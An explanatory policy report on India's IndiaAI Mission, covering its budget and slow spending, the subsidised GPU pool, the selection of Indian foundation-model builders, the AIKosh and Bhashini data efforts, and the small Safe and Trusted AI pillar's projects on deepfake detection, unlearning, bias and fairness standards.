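# The IndiaAI Mission: India's national AI programme and its Safe and Trusted AI pillar

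## What the Mission is, how it began and how it is paid for

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's programme for artificial intelligence. The Union Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. It subsidises computing power for startups and researchers, and funds Indian AI models, a public store of data, applications for government, university fellowships, startup finance and a small programme of safety work. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for it.

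Indian budgets use crore (10 million) and lakh (100,000), so the outlay comes to roughly ₹104 billion. The fiscal year runs from April to March. MeitY divides the Mission into seven components, which it calls pillars, each with its own budget line.

### From a strategy paper to a Cabinet decision

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, without an approved budget. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, traces AI's standing as a national priority to that document. NITI Aayog proposed new research centres and a national AI marketplace to support AI research and adoption, and focused on five fields: agriculture, health, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport.

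In 2023, MeitY convened an expert group whose report, *IndiaAI 2023*, appeared that October. The group shifted the emphasis from the fields where AI would be used to the inputs AI developers need. It kept the earlier interest in skills and shared data, and set out plans for public computing capacity, a national datasets platform, startup support, centres of excellence and AI chips.

The Cabinet adopted most of that list. Its decision, published on the Prime Minister's official website, PMIndia, provides for computing infrastructure of at least 10,000 chips through public-private partnership, along with pillars for datasets, skills and startups. It also keeps the marketplace from 2018, as a one-stop shop for AI services and pre-trained models. The Mission does not cover chip-making, which MeitY funds through a separate and much larger semiconductor programme. The Mission's first innovation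 challenge, in August 2024, kept agriculture and health from the five fields of 2018. It replaced smart cities and transport with governance, climate and disaster management, and narrowed education to assistive technology for learning disabilities.

### Who decides and who spends

The Cabinet set a ceiling on the Mission's spending over five years. Each year MeitY asks the finance ministry for part of that total, and Parliament approves the amount. The IndiaAI Independent Business Division (IndiaAI IBD) runs the Mission from day to day. It sits under the Digital India Corporation, which MeitY funds.

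The division has had two chief executives, and both held another large post at the same time. Abhishek Singh, a career civil servant, also headed the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT service. An order of 31 March 2026 moved him to the National Testing Agency, which runs entrance examinations. Business Today's *India AI Mission head Abhishek Singh to move from MeitY to NTA* (2026) reported that the government had named no successor. The post stayed empty for about two months at the start of the Mission's third fiscal year. Saurabh Vijay then received it as an "additional charge", according to Indian Mandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026). He also runs the authority behind Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO* (2026) reported that Sudeep Shrivastava, a MeitY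 joint secretary, became chief operating officer at the same time.

### The seven pillars and their shares

The official budget split comes from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written reply to the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, on 20 December 2024. Nine days earlier, a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house, had asked whether the government had set aside money specifically for computing. The ministry's reply, *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), described every pillar but gave no sums.

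| Pillar | What it funds | ₹ crore | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to AI chips | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Capital for AI startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and teaching labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for public problems | 689.05 | 6.6% |
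| Datasets Platform | Shared data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Tools and research for responsible AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | Administration | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| **Total** | | **10,371.92** | |

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar gets about a fifth of what the Mission set aside for its own overheads.

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train and run AI models. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one GPU. Most of the Mission's GPUs belong to empanelled providers, which are private cloud companies that the government has approved by tender to rent GPUs to Mission users at agreed prices. The Innovation Centre supports foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. When an Indian team builds one in India, the government calls it a sovereign model. AIKosh is the datasets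 pillar's online repository of datasets and models.

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar invites project proposals through an open call, the expression of interest (EoI). It also includes the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of research institutions that the government announced in January 2025. Alongside the Mission, MeitY has issued its non-binding AI Governance Guidelines, which it drafted in January 2025 and finalised that November. The guidelines are part of what officials call the techno-legal approach, which holds that the harms of AI should be addressed with technical tools as well as law.

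Computing's large share of the budget has drawn criticism. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) discusses an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank, which put computing subsidies at over 40% of the allocation. Sahdev judges a subsidy by whether what it funds would happen anyway, and argues that computing gets cheaper every year whether or not India pays for it, while a chip is nearly worthless after about eight years. Sahdev sees India's languages as its real advantage and thinks the money should go into data.

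The budget partly supports this, since the datasets pillar has less than a twentieth of the compute pillar's money. But the gap is somewhat narrower than the table suggests, because MeitY's 2025-26 targets for foundation models include collecting and annotating data in 12 languages. The point about ageing chips is weaker. The Mission mostly subsidises time on machines that providers own, so the providers bear much of the loss in value. Lower prices next year would also be little help to a startup that needs to train a model this year.

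### What the Mission has actually spent

Indian budget papers give three figures for a scheme. The budget estimate is the allocation at the start of the year, the revised estimate is the allocation as adjusted some months later, and the actual is what the ministry spent. In its March 2026 report on MeitY's budget, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology gave the following figures for the Mission, in ₹ crore.

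| Fiscal year | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Actual | Actual as share of revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 | 11% |
| 2025-26 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) | 32% |
| 2026-27 | 1,000.00 | – | – | – |

That makes ₹276.10 crore in the Mission's first 22 months, or 2.7% of the outlay. On 30 December 2025, a day before the cut-off for that figure, the Press Information Bureau published *Transforming India with AI* (2025) with "Over ₹10,300 crore investment" in its subtitle. That number is the Cabinet's five-year ceiling, but a reader could easily mistake it for money already spent.

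The same subtitle advertised 38,000 GPUs, nearly four times the Mission's original target. So many chips probably cost the government so little because providers own them. The government pays nothing to add a GPU to the approved pool, and pays the subsidy only as people use it.

MeitY told the committee that it had spent the early phase setting up institutions, consulting stakeholders and writing guidelines, and that work had sped up in recent months. This explanation is convincing for 2024-25, because bidding for the first cloud tender closed only on 28 November 2024, leaving four months of the fiscal year to sign up providers, admit users and make payments. It explains less about 2025-26, when MeitY received the full ₹2,000 crore it had asked for but spent under 13% of it in nine months.

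The finance ministry trimmed MeitY's 2025-26 budget because of low spending in the first two quarters by schemes including the Mission. For 2026-27, it gave the Mission half of the ₹2,000 crore that MeitY requested. Business Standard (2026) also linked the halved budget to the unspent money. The 2026-27 allocation is 50% below the previous year's budget estimate, but *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026), from the research institute PRS, shows it as a 25% rise on the revised estimate. Menon finds that the Mission has used less than half of its funds in every year since launch, even counting the whole ₹800 crore revised estimate for 2025-26 as spent.

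Outside commentators saw caution in the figures as well as delay. *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) noted that the finance minister mentioned AI about 11 times in the budget speech but announced no large investment in frontier models. The parliamentary committee asked MeitY to account for the low spending, but also wanted the ministry to secure more money in future. Its members raised concerns about the progress of a sovereign model, hardware prices, supply delays, and data centres' use of power and water.

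If MeitY spent its full revised estimate in 2025-26 and spends its full allocation in 2026-27, the Mission will have used about ₹1,819 crore, or 17.5% of the outlay, by March 2027, three years in. To spend the rest on schedule, it would then need more than ₹4,200 crore a year, over four times its present budget. The FutureSkills pillar has eight years of funding, but this lowers the required rate only a little. Unless spending rises very steeply, the Mission will spend far less than the Cabinet's figure.

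### Applications, skills and startups

The application pillar works mostly through competitions. Ministries and other public bodies supply problems, teams submit proposals, and the Mission supports the best of them. The first challenge drew 900 applications, and a contest for tools to handle reports of cybercrime drew 263. By August 2026 the Mission had launched 11 such contests, which had produced 62 prototypes and 20 solutions in use at public institutions, according to a news agency's account of a reply in the Lok Sabha (ANI, 2026, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*). This looks like good progress towards the five-year target of 25 applied projects, but the figures don't show how many people use the deployed tools.

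FutureSkills has much further to go to reach its target of 13,500 fellowships: 8,000 for undergraduates, 5,000 for master's students and 500 for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. In December 2024 MeitY told Parliament that 900 undergraduate and master's students were receiving fellowships annually, yet the Press Information Bureau counted only "over 200" recipients by July 2025. In September 2025 the government opened the scheme to students of medicine, law, commerce and other subjects. The pillar also pays for data and AI labs that teach basic courses in smaller cities. MeitY listed 27 planned labs in December 2024 and had launched 31 of an intended 570 by the end of 2025.

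Startup financing is the third-largest pillar and has produced the least so far. It aims to support 1,050 startups, including 100 deep-tech firms in 2025-26. At the end of 2024, MeitY was still consulting on how the scheme should work. A year later, the one result in the government's summary was a programme with the Paris startup campus Station F and the business school HEC Paris to help ten Indian companies enter the European market. This is useful, but very different from the "risk capital" that the Cabinet decision promised.

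The government uses the name "AI Centre of Excellence" for several kinds of centre. ANI reported that 58 centres had been approved under the Mission across states and union territories, and that 22 centres had started work in 13 of those states and territories. Outside the Mission, the government set up three national centres, for healthcare, agriculture and sustainable cities, and announced a fourth, for education, in the 2025 budget. Five national centres for skilling are also outside the Mission.

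Much other public AI work is also funded outside the Mission's budget. MeitY's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025) lists Bhashini, a translation service for Indian languages, and AIRAWAT, an older public computing platform for AI research. It also lists BharatGen, a university-led project to build multilingual models, which has ₹235.16 crore of its own funding. The Mission has since started supporting BharatGen as well, so BharatGen's results cannot be credited to the Mission's budget alone.

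### Plans for a second phase

Ministers have talked of a larger Mission for some time. Outlook Business' *Explained* described a plan to nearly double the outlay to about ₹20,000 crore, when the government had chosen only four startups to build foundation models. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, outlined what he called Mission 2.0. Its themes are research and development, wider use of AI across the economy, and tools for small businesses, according to Telecom Live's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026). Athrady's *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding* reports that Vaishnaw said the first phase would end within five to six months.

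As of late 2026, no Cabinet decision on record approves a second phase or gives it a budget. The ₹20,000 crore is a reported intention. If the government closes the first phase early, it will have to decide what to do with the thousands of crores that the Cabinet approved in 2024 and MeitY has not spent. A "bigger" second phase could consist partly of that same money.

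## How the Mission supplies computing power, models and data

The Mission's compute scheme works through the empanelled providers: users rent GPUs from them, and the Mission pays part of the bill.

### From tender to GPU

IndiaAI IBD opened the first tender on 16 August 2024. Companies complained at a meeting in September that the terms shut out smaller firms, so the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) lowered the minimum turnover for bidders and changed the chip specifications. Nineteen companies bid and ten passed the technical review, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). MeitY opened their price bids on 22 January 2025.

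Each company quoted an hourly price for every type of chip it could supply. The lowest bidder for a type, known as L1, won a place first, and the others could join by matching that price. Users should therefore pay the same base rate for a given chip at every provider. Approval lasts three years, with an optional fourth. A second round in 2025 added four companies, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology counted 15 providers in July 2026.

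The Mission then pays up to 40% of the user's bill. The table shows the hourly price in rupees of renting one chip in January 2025. The last column applies the full 40% subsidy.

| Chip | Market price listed by MeitY | Lowest bid | User pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 480 | 170 | 102 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 645 | 140 | 84 |
| AMD MI300X | 378 | 210 | 126 |
| Nvidia L40S | 356 | 75 | 45 |
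| Intel Gaudi 2 | 110 | 64 | 38 |
| Nvidia L4 | 221 | 50 | 30 |

The advertised discounts are based on market prices that are not always consistent. MeitY listed a market price of ₹480 for one H100 SXM but ₹11,208 for a server with eight of them, or ₹1,401 per chip. At ₹480 per chip, the server's discount would be 65% rather than the advertised 88%.

MeitY told the Rajya Sabha (2025) that the average winning rate across all chips was ₹115.85 an hour. The subsidy lowers that to about ₹70, close to the ₹65 that the government usually quotes. The ₹65 is probably an average across more and less powerful chips. Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* gave the user price of an H100 as ₹92, which is 60% of the lowest bid in the second round.

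To get a GPU, an applicant registers on IndiaAI's compute portal and submits a project proposal with an estimated bill. The portal automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for about 26 days. A committee decides on anything larger. Applicants must file by the 25th of the month, and the committee publishes its list on the 10th of the next month. Successful applicants have 30 days to start, and they pay their share directly to the provider.

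### How many GPUs there are, and how much people use them

Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the first round produced 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s, against the Cabinet's target of 10,000. MeitY told the Rajya Sabha in March 2025 that providers had offered only 14,517 at the agreed L1 rates. The second round added 15,916 in May 2025, and by September the total had passed 38,000.

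The Mission has also ordered a computer of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion operations a second) for the government itself, to go in a state data centre in Delhi, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*.

Use has grown much more slowly than supply. In February 2026, the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted just over 300 users, with 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs in use. It suggested that slow approvals might be the cause, and noted that MeitY still wanted to add another 25,000 GPUs.

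In July 2026, MeitY told Parliament that it had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours for 237 projects. This figure almost certainly leaves out the model builders. Sarvam AI, the Bengaluru startup that the Mission chose first, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, which comes to about 180 lakh GPU-hours, nearly twice MeitY's total. That total would also be very low for a scheme that had been open for 16 months, since it equals about 245 hours, or ten days, on each of 38,000 GPUs.

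The subsidy figures support the same conclusion. At the average rate, 93.18 lakh GPU-hours cost about ₹108 crore, and a 40% subsidy on that is ₹43 crore. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* puts the portal's running total of subsidies at ₹1,325.87 crore. Model builders could account for most of the difference. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reports that the Mission covers all of their computing costs. If so, the remaining money would buy roughly 1,100 lakh GPU-hours. Together with the hours for the 237 projects, that is enough to run each GPU for about four months. This is a rough estimate of what the Mission has promised, and actual use may be well below it.

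Officials are worried about demand too. One told Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government is therefore likely to encourage providers to sell computing time abroad at commercial rates. It has also changed the terms for its next 10,000 GPUs. It will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and then hand it out to applicants.

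This is a large change because it moves much of the risk that a chip sits idle or loses value from the providers to the state. The new terms could also be expensive. Running 10,000 GPUs for five years takes 43.8 crore GPU-hours, which would cost about ₹5,000 crore at ₹115 an hour, more than the compute pillar's entire budget. Unless MeitY buys mostly cheap chips or only part of their time, it will need money from a second phase.

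### Is the GPU pool a public utility?

Vaishnaw calls the GPU pool a "common compute layer", a national resource for anyone from a doctoral student in a small city to a startup founder, according to ETV Bharat's *IndiaAI Mission Expands Compute Power, Foundation Model Development*. The idea would be familiar to Indians from what the government calls digital public infrastructure. The best-known examples are Aadhaar and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). UPI is a shared system that lets people with accounts at different banks pay each other through many competing apps.

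Like UPI, the GPU pool relies on private companies to provide the service, while the state sets the common terms and small users get the same price as large ones. Unlike UPI, though, the Mission has to ration access, because a GPU that is training one team's model can't train another's at the same time. One more UPI payment costs almost nothing and takes nothing from other users.

The Mission limits access partly through eligibility rules. Startups need experience in AI and either ₹50 lakh in annual revenue or ₹1 crore in funding, according to IndiaAI. Researchers need an h-index of at least five, meaning at least five papers with five or more citations each, or an equivalent record.

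The Takshashila Institution proposes a system closer to UPI, in which users could spend vouchers with any cloud company that follows open technical standards. In return, users would have to publish the models and datasets they made. This would remove much of the paperwork, although someone would still have to decide who gets the vouchers.

### Choosing the model builders

Vaishnaw opened the call for Indian foundation models on 30 January 2025, ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. DeepSeek had reported training the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 GPUs, which made a modest national effort look more promising. In March, the government's press office, PIB, said India's 18,693 GPUs were nearly nine times DeepSeek's capacity. The comparison is weak because DeepSeek used its chips together on one model, while the Mission's are spread across many providers and users.

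DeepSeek probably affected the Mission's timing and ambition more than its plan. The Cabinet had set aside money for Indian models in March 2024, and the GPU tender was five months old when DeepSeek released R1.

The call covered large and small language models and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Applicants had to train on Indian datasets. The Mission had received 506 proposals by the end of April. On 26 April, it chose Sarvam to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) announced three more teams on 30 May. Soket AI was to build another open-source model with 120 billion parameters, Gnani AI a voice model with 14 billion, and Gan AI a text-to-speech model with 70 billion.

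The Mission selected eight more teams in September 2025, including BharatGen, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra. Aryan reported in *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs* that Vaishnaw had by then come to prefer small models for particular fields, such as medicine, farming or law. By July 2026 the Mission had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large models and eight for small ones.

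The teams keep the intellectual property in their models. They receive grants and computing credits as they reach agreed milestones, and the government can take equity by mutual agreement. Sarvam, for example, issued debt to the government in the form of debentures that must convert into shares. The government expected to end up with 1-2% of the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* in June 2026.

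At Sarvam's valuation of about $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The reported GPU award would cost about ₹250 crore, or just under $30 million, at the lowest January 2025 bid for a six-month rental. On paper, the state could recover between half and all of that cost. This seems a fair bargain for the public if the company does well. However, the stake gives the public no right to use the model, and the Mission has no general rule that teams must release their work openly.

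### What the teams have released

Sarvam-M, released in May 2025, caused the most argument. Sarvam made the 24-billion-parameter model by further training an open model from the French company Mistral. It reported average gains over the original of about 20% on Indian-language tests and 21.6% on mathematics. Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, called the response embarrassing because the model had only 23 downloads in its first two days. Others defended Sarvam for building skills that India needs.

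Two days of downloads are a weak measure of a model's quality. The more serious objection is that adapting a French model does not make India independent in AI. But Sarvam-M is poor evidence of the Mission's success or failure, because it appeared less than a month after the Mission selected its developer.

Sarvam's later models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, are a better test. The larger has slightly fewer parameters than the 120 billion planned. MeitY's July 2026 reply to Parliament lists both, along with a speech-to-speech model from Gnani, a video generator from Avataar AI and models from BharatGen. BharatGen covers 22 Indian languages and combines text, speech and images. Its Param2 model, released in February 2026, has 17 billion parameters.

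The reply gives no test scores, so it can't be used to rank these models against foreign ones. Sarvam itself compared its 105-billion-parameter model with open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) of similar size, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025. Newer open-weight models perform much better than the ones Sarvam used for comparison.

The newest release is Chariot-1, a language model and a speech generator, which the government launched on 26 November 2026. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes its developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, as one of the first four teams. No company of that name was on MeitY's list in May 2025, so one of the four may have changed its name.

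Chariot's IndicShift method is designed to reduce the number of tokens, the small pieces into which a language model cuts text before processing it, that Indian languages need. Models designed mainly for English tend to cut Indian scripts into many more pieces, making each sentence slower and more expensive to process. Many Indian scripts have matching letters, so IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350. Chariot reports that Indian text then needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's GPT tokeniser, and that the model does 5-8% better in Indian languages for the same amount of computing. It also reports training three sizes of model together 62% faster than it could have separately.

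These are the developer's own figures, and "up to" describes the best case. Still, IndicShift is open source, so other teams can check the claim and use the method.

### AIKosh and Bhashini

AIKosh opened in March 2025 and had 367 datasets by the end of May. By December it had more than 5,500 datasets and 251 AI models across 20 sectors, according to the Press Information Bureau. Government bodies and outside organisations both contribute. The site scores datasets for quality and requires permission to access some of them, according to Inc42's launch report, *Govt Launches Compute Portal & AIKosha To Supercharge India's AI Ambitions*.

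Use has lagged here as well. By December 2025, AIKosh had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, or fewer than five downloads per item. An earlier count found about 890 datasets and 13,000 downloads. The collection had grown sixfold while downloads only doubled, which suggests that developers had little interest in many of the additions.

Much of the most valuable data is also hard to share because it concerns identifiable people or belongs to someone. In October 2026 MeitY published a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). A university could also run a data trust, holding an industry's data securely and setting rules for its use. Vaishnaw suggested a pilot at IIT Hyderabad, an engineering institute, according to Times of Oman's *India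 to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

Bhashini, the government's translation service, supplies language datasets and models to AIKosh. When it started in 2022, some Indian languages had no digital data at all. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said in Webindia123's *Data is the oil for AI models* (2026) that field workers at first showed people pictures, recorded them talking about the pictures and had the speech translated. Bhashini then turned to volunteers, and state governments now run paid and unpaid collection campaigns with it. Goa, for example, is collecting Konkani data.

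Bhashini's models now handle over 24 million requests a day. Sahdev considers this traffic one of the world's largest live streams of Indian-language use, and thinks its lasting value is as a record of that use. This may be true, but people who ask a public service for a translation may not have agreed to let anyone train a model on their words. Sahdev accepts that the government must first settle who owns the data and what consent covers.

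### The case against putting computing first

Sahdev's stronger argument for moving money from chips to data is that Indian-language data is getting harder to collect. Machine-written text is filling the web and crowding out rare words and regional usage. Elderly speakers are dying before anyone records them, and privacy law is making large collections more expensive. Sahdev wants any additional money to go to paid fieldwork and to digitising archives such as court records and All India Radio's tapes.

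The Mission could do this without giving up much computing. Tripling the datasets budget would cost about ₹400 crore, less than a tenth of the compute pillar's budget, and the Mission has far more than that unspent.

The claim about falling chip prices fits less well with what companies report. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) found that founders were waiting three or four months for GPUs and that one robotics company had seen industrial chip prices swing by a factor of two or three.

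The companies reporting these shortages and the official who complained of weak demand in the same month were talking about different things. Juspay, a payments company, wants GPUs allocated to it for its own use. Many young startups already get free credits from commercial clouds, so a 40% discount has little appeal to them. Experts who spoke to Akshita Singh for *India's AI compute race* said the Mission's pool also has drawbacks. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said that many of the pool's GPUs suit inference (running a finished model) better than training the most advanced models. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, said that a seven-day limit on leases puts longer training runs at risk.

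More GPUs offered on the same terms would therefore probably sit idle too. Longer leases and quicker approvals would help users more.

Other critics say, correctly, that the whole effort is too small to produce a frontier model. Yotta, one of the Mission's providers, is preparing to order 50,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs for about $7.5 billion (Das Gupta, 2026, *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs*). That is roughly six times the Mission's five-year outlay. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY told Singh that India should concentrate its GPUs on a few deserving teams. That would help those teams train larger models but would not close a gap of this size.

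A third group would leave large models to others and pay for applications. Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of Aadhaar, has long taken this view. Demand partly supports it, since Kate estimates that over 60% of startups asking for GPUs want them for inference. The compute subsidy already covers inference, so the real dispute is over the ₹1,971 crore for building models.

Supporters of that spending want India to have models that no foreign company or government can withdraw. A model whose weights are stored on Indian servers offers this protection. The GPU pool offers less protection because it depends on chips from American companies, and US policy could restrict the supply of new ones.

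Judging by what the teams have released, the better argument for this money is that it builds skill. Subbarao says that India lacks researchers who can design new kinds of models and prepare data for them, and people learn this mostly by training models themselves. IndicShift is a good example of the benefit, since foreign laboratories have less reason to work on Indian scripts. But other Indian teams can build on it only because Chariot chose to publish it. If skill is the main return on the money, the Mission should make open publication a condition of support.

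## What the Safe and Trusted AI pillar does

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar pays Indian universities, companies and nonprofits to develop tools, frameworks and standards for responsible AI. Its principles come from *Towards Responsible AI for All*, which NITI Aayog published in two parts in 2021. The first part set out seven principles: safety and reliability, inclusivity and non-discrimination, equality, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and the protection of positive human values. The second discussed how government, companies and universities could put them into practice.

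MeitY told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that it wanted the pillar to reflect these principles and to produce 25 tools and frameworks, trained on Indian data and suited to Indian needs. The pillar's ₹20.46 crore comes to at most about ₹82 lakh (under $100,000) for each. That could support a small university team for a year or two, but it would cover little of the cost of a permanent testing laboratory.

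### How the pillar chooses projects

IndiaAI IBD publishes a call for proposals on listed themes. Universities, research bodies, startups, companies and civil society groups can respond. A committee with technical expertise reviews the proposals, and the Mission funds the winners to build what they proposed. The official lists of winners don't include grant amounts or deadlines.

The first call drew over 2,000 proposals, and the government announced eight winners in October 2024, according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (2024). The second call opened on 10 December 2024 and drew just over 400 proposals. The government chose five of them ten months later, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). Fewer than one in 250 proposals succeeded in the first call,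 which may have put some teams off applying again.

The table combines that announcement with the list of first-call projects in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a reply to the Rajya Sabha by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The IITs, NITs and IIITs are engineering institutes, and TEC is the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the telecom department's standards body.

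| Call | Theme | Institutions | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Removing data from generative models |
| 1 | Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Artificial data to reduce bias |
| 1 | Bias | NIT Raipur | Reducing bias in healthcare AI |
| 1 | Explainable AI | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph | Explainable, private AI for security |
| 1 | Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC | Privacy-preserving machine learning |
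| 1 | Ethical certification | IIIT Delhi, TEC | Tools to assess fairness |
| 1 | Algorithm auditing | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source audit toolkit |
| 1 | Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | Track-LLM, risk assessment for language models |
| 2 | Deepfakes | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Saakshya |
| 2 | Deepfakes | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic services | AI Vishleshak |
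| 2 | Deepfakes | IIT Kharagpur | Real-time voice detector |
| 2 | Bias | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Gender bias in farming models |
| 2 | Penetration testing | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, security tests for generative AI |

Three of the second call's five awards went to deepfake detection. The call also invited proposals on watermarking and labelling, ethical frameworks, and risk assessment, but none of the awards went to those themes. The lack of an award for watermarking and labelling is odd, because the government's rules on synthetic media now depend on labels.

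The Mission has 12 projects to go to reach its target of 25, and it added none in the year after October 2025.

### Detecting deepfakes

The deepfake projects address crimes that the police already deal with. The home ministry told the parliamentary committee that criminals use faked video and audio in investment scams, often with invented endorsements from famous people. Its cybercrime centre had sent platforms takedown notices for 175 web addresses hosting deepfakes or other unlawful AI content.

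Developers train a basic detector on many real and fake recordings until it learns the traces that generating software leaves, such as unnatural skin texture or lips that don't quite match the sound. The detector then scores how likely each new recording is to be fake. A new generator leaves different traces, so a detector that does well on familiar fakes can fail on the latest ones.

Saakshya's full title describes it as a "multi-agent, RAG-enhanced framework" for detecting and governing deepfakes. In a multi-agent system, several AI programs share the work. One might examine the picture, another the sound, and a third might weigh their findings. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model looks up relevant documents before it answers. Saakshya might look up descriptions of known fakes or the rules on what platforms must remove.

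If this design works, the team could add a newly discovered kind of fake to the document store without retraining the whole detector, and the system could explain its verdict in words. But language models also write convincing explanations for wrong answers, and a mistake by one agent can cause errors in the next.

AI Vishleshak is a detector for audio-visual deepfakes and forged handwritten signatures. IIT Mandi's team wants it to resist small changes that a forger makes to fool it (adversarial robustness), work on recordings unlike those in its training data (domain generalisation), and show which features led to its result (explainability).

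Explainability is especially important here because the project's partner is a state forensic service, whose findings may be used in court. The home ministry told the committee that its own forensic laboratories do not yet use AI to examine forged documents because the technology needs more validation. AI Vishleshak could help fill that gap and, unlike many research projects, it has a likely user from the start.

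IIT Kharagpur's voice detector has to work in real time, which makes detection harder in one respect. If it is to warn people during phone calls, it will have only a few seconds of sound to analyse, and phone networks compress that sound, which removes some of the detail a detector needs.

The Press Information Bureau announced the three detectors without accuracy figures or test data. The rate of false alarms will matter as much as the number of fakes they catch. If one call in 10,000 used a cloned voice and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every fake it caught, and most people would soon ignore it. A forensic laboratory examining one suspicious video can tolerate a higher error rate because it has other evidence to check.

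### Unlearning and bias

IIT Jodhpur's other project deals with machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Retraining the model from scratch without that data is sure to work, but it is far too expensive for a large model, so most methods adjust the trained model instead. A common one raises the model's error on the data it should forget while keeping its error low on everything else.

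Researchers can test the result by comparing the adjusted model with one that was never trained on the data. They also try to extract the deleted material. The second test matters because the information often remains in the model after it stops appearing in the outputs, and a little further training can bring it back.

India has a practical reason to fund this work because its 2023 data protection act requires companies to erase personal data they no longer need, which is easy in a database but very hard in a trained model. The same methods could also help developers remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, from a model before they release it. The official list gives only the project's title, "Machine Unlearning in Generative Foundation Models", so it's not clear whether the team is working on either use.

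The project by Digital Futures Lab and Karya is much narrower. It will measure gender bias in language models that advise farmers and produce a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a public good. One way to build such a test is to ask the same question about seeds or credit twice, once as a woman and once as a man, and compare the answers. Foreign developers are unlikely to make this test. The project could be useful even on a small budget, because every team building a farming chatbot could run the test.

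### The fairness standard

TEC has written a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. According to the parliamentary committee's report, assessors first work out how likely a system is to be biased, then choose thresholds for the fairness measures, and finally test the system against those thresholds. The results contribute to a combined fairness rating.

For a model that approves loans, the assessors might decide that gender is the main risk and that women's approval rate should be at least 80% of men's. If the model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 75% and the model fails.

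The second step matters a lot because measures of fairness can conflict. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a model generally can't approve both groups at the same rate and also be equally accurate for both by every measure. A single combined rating is easy to understand, but it can hide which kind of fairness the assessors chose.

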